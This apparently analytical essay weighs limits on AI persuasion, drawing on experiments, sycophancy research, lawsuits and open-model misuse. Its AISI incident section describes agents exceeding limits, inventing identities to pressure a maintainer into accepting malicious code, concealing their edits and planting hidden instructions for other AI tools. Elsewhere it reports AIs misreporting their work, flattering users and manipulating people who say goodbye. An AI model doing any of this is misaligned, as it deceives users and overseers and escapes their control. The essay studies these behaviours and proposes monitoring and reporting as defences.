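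*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a fictional example of an AI assistant that manipulates a politician. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so he now listens to it. The AI then claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. A think tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by his chief of staff all seem to confirm the claim, but each traces back to the same AI. When he asks for the evidence against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest it can find.

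The AI in this story hardly has to argue, because so many of its earlier claims were right that the politician has trouble noticing this one needs checking. An AI could do much the same without stating a falsehood, by showing him only some of the true evidence. He would have to be alert all the time, because the AI would need to succeed only occasionally. The post assumes an AI that outperforms people at every kind of remote work, which is well beyond current systems.

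In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a reader objects that the real problem is that people are tempted to defer to a competent adviser, which has little to do with how persuasive the adviser is. The reader adds that human technical advisers also exaggerate the threats in their field, and democracies have survived them. The post's author replies that an AI would reach more decision-makers than a human adviser can, and would summarize much of what they read.

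That reply works best for an office where everyone uses the same AI. A politician whose staff and rivals use different systems is closer to the familiar case of having several biased advisers. The reader's objection also creates a problem for persuasion limits, because if an AI earns trust through good advice, a developer can reduce that trust only by making the advice worse.

### How far the political experiments carry over

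Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, says there is definitive evidence that AI is more persuasive than expert humans, but that evidence comes from single conversations with strangers about policy issues and small donations to charity.

An AI might have more influence over the people who supervise it, because an engineer reads its output as part of her job, whereas a campaign has to pay for attention. Most of the effect on policy opinions faded within months, but approving a request takes only a few seconds, and the consequences may be irreversible. Even if the average effect is small, a few people could be easy to convince, and convincing one of them may be enough.

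Other differences make supervisors harder to persuade than survey participants. An engineer who bypasses a security rule risks her job, while a participant who moves a slider from 40 to 52 risks nothing. The engineer can also ask a colleague first. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a biased chatbot that didn't bring up politics itself barely changed the views of people who used it regularly.

A closer test would follow people who rely on an AI at work for months, then have the AI recommend something their employer's rules forbid. Without such a test, the political results are weak evidence either way.

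### The agent that pressed a software maintainer

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent had tried to get help through deception. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which AISI ran a challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the open internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

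In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of any resulting harm.

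This closely matches the first three steps of the argument. The agent needed an approval that only a person could give, and it tried to get that approval by deceiving the person, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems have harmful goals of their own, because AISI had given the agent its goal. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits. But in other runs the agent exceeded those limits even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

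Outside experts disagreed about how much to infer from the case. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several developers have behaved similarly, even though preventing it would be worth billions of dollars to those developers. Mitchell's point matters for judging the agent's goals, but a maintainer faces the same danger whether the goal came from the agent or its operator.

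The attempt failed, so the case is poor evidence of persuasive skill. However, AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A less persuasive agent might have been slightly less likely to succeed, but it could still have invented supporters.

### An AI with a hidden goal

Experiments that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026 come closer to measuring what an AI with a hidden goal can achieve in conversation. The nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, investment and health.

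About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages each way with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told either to manipulate them or not to deceive them.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people to act on their opinions. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In the health task, they compared two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.

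The AI did best on investment, where both versions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but neither had a clear effect on donations. On health, only the version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards, and neither version had a clear effect on what people did.

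Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards may have made it less engaging on that subject. If so, ordinary safety training can weaken persuasion on a sensitive subject. Such training may also have a drawback, because people rated the AI as less knowledgeable and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which could explain part of the difference.

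The results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. A developer that tests a model only on Americans therefore learns little about how it would affect officials in India.

These studies show what a model can do with a given goal, but they can't show whether a model would develop such a goal or how much it could achieve over months. For ethical reasons, the researchers also couldn't try to talk anyone into something seriously harmful.

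### Persuasion that nobody requested

Before today's chatbots were widely used at work, researchers raised the possibility that AI systems might persuade people without being asked to. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that lasting relationships with users would make AI systems more persuasive.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined everyday conversations with five models and found spontaneous persuasion in virtually all of the conversations. The models relied mostly on logic and numbers, but used more emotional strategies in conversations about mental health. This is less alarming than it may sound, because people had come for information or advice, and it is hard to give good advice without giving reasons.

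A model that argues for harmful ideas without being told to would be more worrying. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Emergent Persuasion*, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran the Attempt to Persuade Eval without its instruction to persuade, and recorded whether the model tried to change the simulated user's mind in its first reply.

The researchers first tried steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, to make it behave as if it were evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Steering did not reliably make it persuade more. They then retrained the model in two ways. One used harmful replies typical of an "evil" character. The other used only factual arguments about harmless topics, after they had removed 280 deceptive arguments.

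| Topic | Original model | After training on honest arguments | After training on the "evil" character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Acts almost everyone condemns | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The second column matters most for developers, since a company could easily train a sales or coaching model on honest arguments. The original model usually acknowledged several points of view, while the retrained one often took a side. The rise for conspiracy theories is large, but the other two are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each category had only 100 statements and Chang and colleagues reported one training run. A 7-billion-parameter model may also behave differently from the much larger ones that most people use.

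AI systems already mislead users in a cruder way, by misreporting their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes systems that exaggerate their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. A user who believes such a report may approve bad work without hearing any argument for it, and making the model worse at arguing would not make its reports more accurate.

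### Payment, threats and hacking

A system that cannot persuade people might get what it needs in other ways. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, as long as the target believes the AI will follow through. Neither takes much skill in argument. An AI with money could also hire people for small jobs without telling them the purpose.

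Hacking may not require anyone's cooperation. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach shared software exploits and login credentials with each other for weeks. In the AISI test, agents combined social pressure with technical methods, including hidden instructions meant to manipulate other people's AI coding tools.

These alternatives weaken the fourth step of the argument but do not refute it. An AI has to get money before it can pay anyone, and a person it threatens has a reason to call the police. Developers may also require human approval where their technical defences are strong, which would make persuading the approver the easiest way past them. Limiting the AI's ability to persuade would then reduce the danger, though not as much as if persuasion were its only option.

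The step also assumes that recruitment takes a lot of skill, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could find people to act for it without being extraordinarily persuasive. The essay concedes that religions find it hard to convert adults. But an AI that can contact many people can look for the few who already sympathize with it or are willing to take orders, instead of trying to convert typical adults.

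### Which limits would still work

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers how a developer could justify using a model internally when it might manipulate staff. The developer could argue that the model is unable to manipulate them, that safeguards would stop it in time, or that it would not try.

None of these arguments is a strong reason for the kind of refusals that Kowal and colleagues measured, because a misaligned system would act without being asked. Training a model not to persuade people on its own initiative is more relevant, and it could stop the habit that Chang and colleagues produced by accident. It is less reliable against a system with unintended goals, because training has already failed to give that system the goals its developer intended. The 2026 post gives the same reason for doubting that training such a system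 to seek the truth would work.

Removing the ability to persuade would work even if the system ignored its rules. But an AI can gain trust by being good at its job, and a developer can't remove that competence without losing most of the reason for using the AI. In the test, s could be substantial but c would be very high. Refusals have a low c, but their s is close to zero for this kind of harm.

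Developers can still avoid making models more persuasive than their work requires. Barnes recommends not building systems that are too good at persuasion, and not training them on naive customer feedback, which rewards telling people what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does, so these choices could make a real difference. A company loses little if it doesn't reward its coding assistant for changing people's opinions.

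Models would be less persuasive if developers didn't deliberately train them to persuade, but they might not stay that way. Ordinary updates can make a model more persuasive by accident, so developers would have to test each new version. How fast models would become more persuasive without such training is uncertain. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that AI will surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion, because humans have been evolving to persuade for much longer than to do mathematics. The commenter also doubts this guess, given how well AI already argues.

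### Watching for attempts

Monitoring leaves a model's abilities intact, so it has much smaller drawbacks than removing them. In the AISI incident, the unauthorized activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. A system designed to watch the agents as they worked might have caught them days earlier, but AISI didn't have one. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents.

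Developers would do better to monitor a system's actions than how manipulative its language sounds. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while vilifying other people was associated with more. None of the techniques was significantly associated with what participants did. A filter for emotional language could therefore miss the most effective messages. Actions such as researching overseers or opening accounts under invented names are easier to recognize than manipulative language.

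A hypothetical example shows how much reporting can help. Suppose a system approaches 50 employees one at a time, and each has a 2% chance of agreeing to break a rule. If nobody reports the approach, the chance that at least one agrees is 64%. Halving the system's persuasive skill, so each employee has a 1% chance of agreeing, lowers this to about 40%. If each employee's chance of agreeing stays at 2%, but half of those approached report it and the first report ends the attempt, the chance that at least one agrees falls to about 4%.

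Reporting helps only if people recognize that something is wrong, and the politician with the trusted AI would have had nothing to report. For such cases the 2026 post suggests using several AI systems that can expose each other's lies, and not giving all copies of one system a large shared memory. Its author doubts that the systems would always be willing or able to expose each other. Officials could also check important claims with people whose information doesn't come through the AI. That takes time, and the author expects officials who distrust their AI to lose out to rivals who simply follow their AI's advice.

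## Whether chatbot harms come from flattery rather than persuasive skill

The best-documented harms to chatbot users mostly involve systems that agreed with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Researchers often blame such cases on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the truth. Flattery takes little skill in argument, so limiting persuasive skill might not prevent this kind of harm.

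### How training rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT models after their general training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good replies. The model then writes its own replies, which OpenAI scores using "reward signals" such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

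Suppose many users ask a chatbot about bad business plans. If 70% of users click thumbs-up when they receive praise, but only 50% do when they receive honest criticism, training on those clicks will make praise more likely. Over millions of replies, the model learns to praise plans in general, even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

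OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy, because users will also rate a model highly if it has learned to please them.

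Some users also want a flattering model. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o, and users complained that the new model was cold. A day later, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

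The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. In one of those experiments, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

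These figures compare agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much harm the agreement did on its own. Part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Sycophancy also affects political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People chose the sycophantic chatbots more often and considered them unbiased.

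People enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation, but the one-sided facts changed their opinions. Flattery and persuasive skill are therefore less distinct than the objection implies. A model that finds ten facts in favour of what someone already thinks uses much the same ability as one that finds ten facts against it. Making a model worse at finding facts might reduce both effects, but it would also make the model much less useful.

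Ordinary chatbots may not do this damage on average. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to share. People said which way they were leaning, then talked to a standard chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or neither, before making their final choice.

The standard chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. The more sycophantic version had a smaller moderating effect, but it did not push people further apart than no conversation did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected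 the standard chatbot to push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery, because the chatbot still mentioned things people had overlooked. People also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They may want some agreement, but not much more than current models provide.

For everyday decisions, an ordinary chatbot probably does more good than harm. But an average over short tasks can hide serious harm to a few people, and it doesn't measure what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for months.

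### From agreement to delusion

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how a long conversation could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Their simulated user starts out thinking vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In each of 100 rounds she expresses an opinion, and the more she believes vaccines are dangerous, the more likely she is to say so. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, assuming the chatbot chose the fact impartially.

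In the simulation, vaccines are safe, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. A fact that points towards danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Being 99% sure of the danger requires odds of 99 to 1, and she passes that level once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

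An impartial chatbot mentions a fact that points towards danger 40% of the time, so she will almost always learn the truth. Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks the fact that best fits what she just said. If she expresses a worry, it can support that worry whenever at least one of the two facts points towards danger, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Her worry will probably grow, making her more likely to express it again.

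Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Users became 99% sure of a falsehood more often as sycophancy increased. Preventing the chatbot from lying made this less common but did not eliminate it. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not eliminate it either. A ban on deception would therefore leave some of this harm in place. However, the simulation leaves out other sources of information, such as a doctor whom a real user could ask.

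Real conversations also contain a lot of flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and showed signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

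The study did not compare its participants with ordinary users, whose chatbots also flatter them, so it can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. Besides agreeing with users, the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship.

### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says he misused the product and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, years before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

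Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions. Others followed in 2026, including three announced on 16 October by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

Some of the allegations fit the flattery explanation well. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened the delusions he shared with it. Other allegations concern a failure to act. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a parent's claim that the chatbot did too little to prevent a suicide.

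In other cases, the chatbot allegedly pushed someone in a direction he had not chosen. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* describes a passage in the Raine complaint in which Adam wanted his family to discover his plan and stop him, but ChatGPT told him to keep it secret. A chatbot that only agreed with him would have supported that wish.

The parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15 in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT steered him over three months from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT led him into these conversations unprompted. If that is true, the harm came from persuasion. It would be closer to sycophancy if ChatGPT was following an interest he had already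 expressed, and a court would need the full conversations to tell which happened.

The number of people harmed is very uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling collected by the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and news reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. OpenAI has estimated how common mental health problems, including suicidal intentions, are among its users, according to Moore and colleagues. Such estimates include many people who would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so we can learn little about H from them. But ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, so a serious harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 9,000 people.

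### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users instead of agreeing with them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps responded to 200 goodbyes each. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so companion apps don't have to.

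The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six fixed replies, after which people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
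| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In 75% of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

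An extra minute and a half is a small harm, though it could add up for someone who talks to a companion every night. The experiment is more useful as evidence about skill, because each reply was a short fixed message that the researchers took from their test of the apps, and even a very weak model could use it. A limit on persuasive skill would therefore do almost nothing to stop this tactic, while a rule against pressuring people who want to leave could stop it with little downside.

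Flattery can also make later persuasion easier. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the AI 6–9% more when it agreed with them and were 13% more likely to say they would return for advice. A company could use that trust to sell something, and a misaligned system could use it to get a favour. But these experiments did not test whether flattered people were easier to persuade of a view they did not already hold.

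### A conversation with a deluded user

Suppose a man who has barely slept for a week tells a chatbot that he has found a formula for predicting lottery numbers. He plans to spend his £20,000 savings on tickets tomorrow. A sycophantic model calls the formula remarkable and helps him work out how many tickets to buy.

A model whose training stops it from arguing might set out the case for and against the formula and add that the decision is his. He may take this as permission, as people often did with neutral replies in research by Cheng and colleagues. The reply also gives him no particular reason to wait.

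A model that can persuade would try to stop him. It could explain that past draws don't affect future ones, so fitting old results doesn't show that a formula works. If he still believed in it, the model could suggest that he write down a prediction for the next draw and buy one ticket, since a working formula would still work next week. It could then ask how he has been sleeping, and urge him to call his sister and a doctor before he touches his savings.

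All of this is persuasion, and it may not work. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. But he could agree to wait a week or call his sister while still believing in the formula. He could also switch to a more agreeable chatbot. And a model that readily contradicts people will sometimes contradict someone who is right.

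The evidence that AI can help in such cases is indirect. Chatbots that challenged people made them less certain of their political views, and other experiments, on AI in health communication, have tested whether dialogue can correct false beliefs. The sycophancy experiments described here did not involve people in a psychiatric crisis.

A developer could make an exception for users in danger if the limit works through refusals or training, but not if the model has lost the ability to persuade.

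### How much of the harm is sycophancy

Nobody has measured how much chatbot harm comes from sycophancy. Sycophancy probably causes more than half of the documented psychological harm to users, because chatbots kept agreeing with users in most of the conversations that researchers have examined, and many lawsuits allege the same. It probably causes a much smaller share of the harm from propaganda, where the message comes from someone with their own agenda.

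The share matters a great deal for a limit on skill. Call it f, and suppose that removing a model's persuasive ability prevents 40% of the other harm but makes the harm from sycophancy 10% worse, because the model can no longer talk people out of bad ideas. The share of all harm prevented is then:

s = 0.4 × (1 − f) − 0.1 × f = 0.4 − 0.5f

Suppose a limit on AI persuasion prevents 40% of the harm from other causes but increases the harm from sycophancy by 10%. If sycophancy causes a fifth of all harm, the limit prevents 30% of the total. If it causes half, the limit prevents 15%, and if it causes four-fifths, the limit has no net effect. The 40% and 10% are invented, but any limit that works better against other harms than against sycophancy prevents a smaller share of the total as sycophancy's share rises.

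To reduce sycophancy, developers instead have to stop rewarding agreement for its own sake. Their models have to correct people more often, which sometimes means persuading them. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Such tests prevent little useful persuasion, but a company that uses them may lose some customers, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o.

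## Whether attackers would switch to open models

Limiting one model's persuasion only briefly delays a propagandist who can switch to an equally persuasive model. Premise 3, that limits would prevent a large part of the harm, therefore assumes that misusers can't easily replace the leading commercial models. The obvious replacement is an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or ban them.

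Suppose a limit stops the leading commercial models from persuading anyone on a misuser's behalf. Let u be the share of the harm that misusers do with those models, w the share of that harm that comes from people who would switch, and r the persuasiveness of the replacement compared with the original. If harm rises in proportion to persuasiveness, then

s = u × (1 − w × r)

For example, suppose misusers do 80% of their harm with commercial models, people who would switch cause three-quarters of that, and the open models they switch to are 90% as persuasive. Then s = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.26, so the limit prevents about a quarter of the harm.

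### A small open model trained to persuade

The best evidence on r comes from the earlier British study of 19 models. Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to be more persuasive. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computing power to train, by outside estimates.

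| Model | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B without persuasion training | about 6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B with persuasion training | about 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 |

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarizes this result as a small model matching or exceeding much larger frontier models. That is true for the older GPT-4o, where r is about 1, but r is only about 0.76 for the March 2025 version. These figures come from different experiments in the same project, so small differences between them mean little.

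A commercial model also helped the small one by picking the most promising of its draft replies. This was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had customized through OpenAI's service. At an average of nine minutes each, the roughly 56,000 conversations it learned from would take about 8,400 hours of people's time. A state could pay for that, but a lone fraudster probably couldn't. An open model might be able to do the picking instead, though the researchers didn't test this. They also think their method understates what such training could achieve.

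A later experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political issues. A small open model trained on persuasive writing changed their attitudes about three times as much as GPT-4 did. But GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which is surprising given how well similar models have done elsewhere. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and participants read texts instead of having a conversation.

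### Why persuasion is cheap to copy

Persuasion in conversation seems to depend heavily on making many relevant claims quickly. Almost any modern model can do this, so persuasion is probably easier to copy than abilities that depend on rare knowledge or very large models. Capping the length and speed of a commercial model's messages removes the advantage of rapid claims, but someone who runs an open model can set the length and speed himself.

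Copying is even easier because the claims don't have to be true. In the experiments against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A small model that knows less can make inaccurate claims where it lacks facts, and its audience mostly won't notice. Larger models are not always more accurate. In one of the British experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as Llama 3.1-8B's.

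However, the number of claims doesn't explain all of the persuasiveness that the open models gained from training. Training led them to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. In that study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the models gained. The rest may have come from choosing better arguments or wording them better. Learning to do this requires data on which replies change people's minds, so it is harder to copy.

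### How far open models are behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones. On its index, which combines many tests of ability, the gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months.

Nobody seems to have measured how far open models lag in persuasion. The general figure may be too low for it, because the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven in reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applied to Epoch AI's index, the general lag would be nearly eight months. Persuasion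 also depends heavily on post-training, which open-model developers may do less well.

There are better reasons to think that the general figure overstates how much misusers would lose. Among commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. General ability is a poor guide too. Epoch AI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 almost the same score, 147.2 and 147.4, but Chen and colleagues estimated that Claude raised support for a policy by 18.6 percentage points and Grok by 11.8. (The difference between those two estimates could be due to chance.)

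Attackers also don't need the newest model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models in the experiments against human persuaders, score 144.7 and 146.7. If persuasiveness follows general ability even roughly, open models can probably already out-persuade skilled people in text. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match frontier models within a year of their release.

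### What misusers have done so far

At least one influence operation seems to have switched to open models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security firm Recorded Future, describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 fake websites in 2025. The firm found evidence that the network generates articles on its own machines with two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, instead of relying on Western AI services. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, so the limits a developer builds into an open model may not last.

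The network did not need a highly persuasive model. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished news stories, which a model had probably reworded. Recorded Future attributes the network's influence to its fake interviews, deepfakes and dossiers, and to the social media influencers who spread them. Llama 3 8B was well over a year old by then, so the network was using a model far weaker than the best open one available.

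The Chinese operators who tried to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi with ChatGPT had other models available. OpenAI says their status reports mentioned AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on their own systems. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, calls such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). One refusal is unlikely to stop an organisation with those resources.

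Many other misusers have stayed with commercial models even though open ones were available. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that was likely defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Advertisements led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men for money. Some scam workers in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. People this careless may not bother to set up an open model themselves.

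We can't tell from this record how many misusers would switch. Most of the people OpenAI caught probably met few refusals, because a request for a short comment or a translation looks harmless. They may have preferred ChatGPT because it was convenient and did what they asked. A strict limit would make it less useful to them, and we need the value of w under such a limit.

Driving misusers away also makes them harder for developers to observe. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* recounts that the user who had asked for the campaign against Takaichi exposed the wider Chinese programme by coming back for help with a status report. If he had done all his writing on a local model, OpenAI would not have seen any of it. A developer that lets a suspicious user carry on with routine editing may therefore learn more than one that refuses everything, although it also gives him some help.

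### Whether limits disarm defenders

Critics of limits can go further and argue that limiting commercial models would make matters worse. Health agencies, fact-checkers and election officials follow the rules of the services they use and attackers don't, so a limit would take AI persuasion away from the people who answer attackers but not from the attackers themselves.

Suppose a false rumour spreads that a measles vaccine has paralysed children in one city. An attacker uses AI to argue with parents in the comments under news stories, and 4,000 parents decide to cancel their appointments. The city's health office posts a reply, which reaches a quarter of them. The reply wins back 30% of the parents it reaches if AI helps write it, and 20% if not. These numbers are invented.

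| Situation | Parents put off | Won back | Still put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4,000 | 300 | 3,700 |
| Limit, and the attacker's open model is just as effective | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Limit, and the open model is 10% less effective | 3,600 | 180 | 3,420 |
| The same, but the health office is exempt | 3,600 | 270 | 3,330 |
| No limit, but the reply reaches half the parents | 4,000 | 600 | 3,400 |

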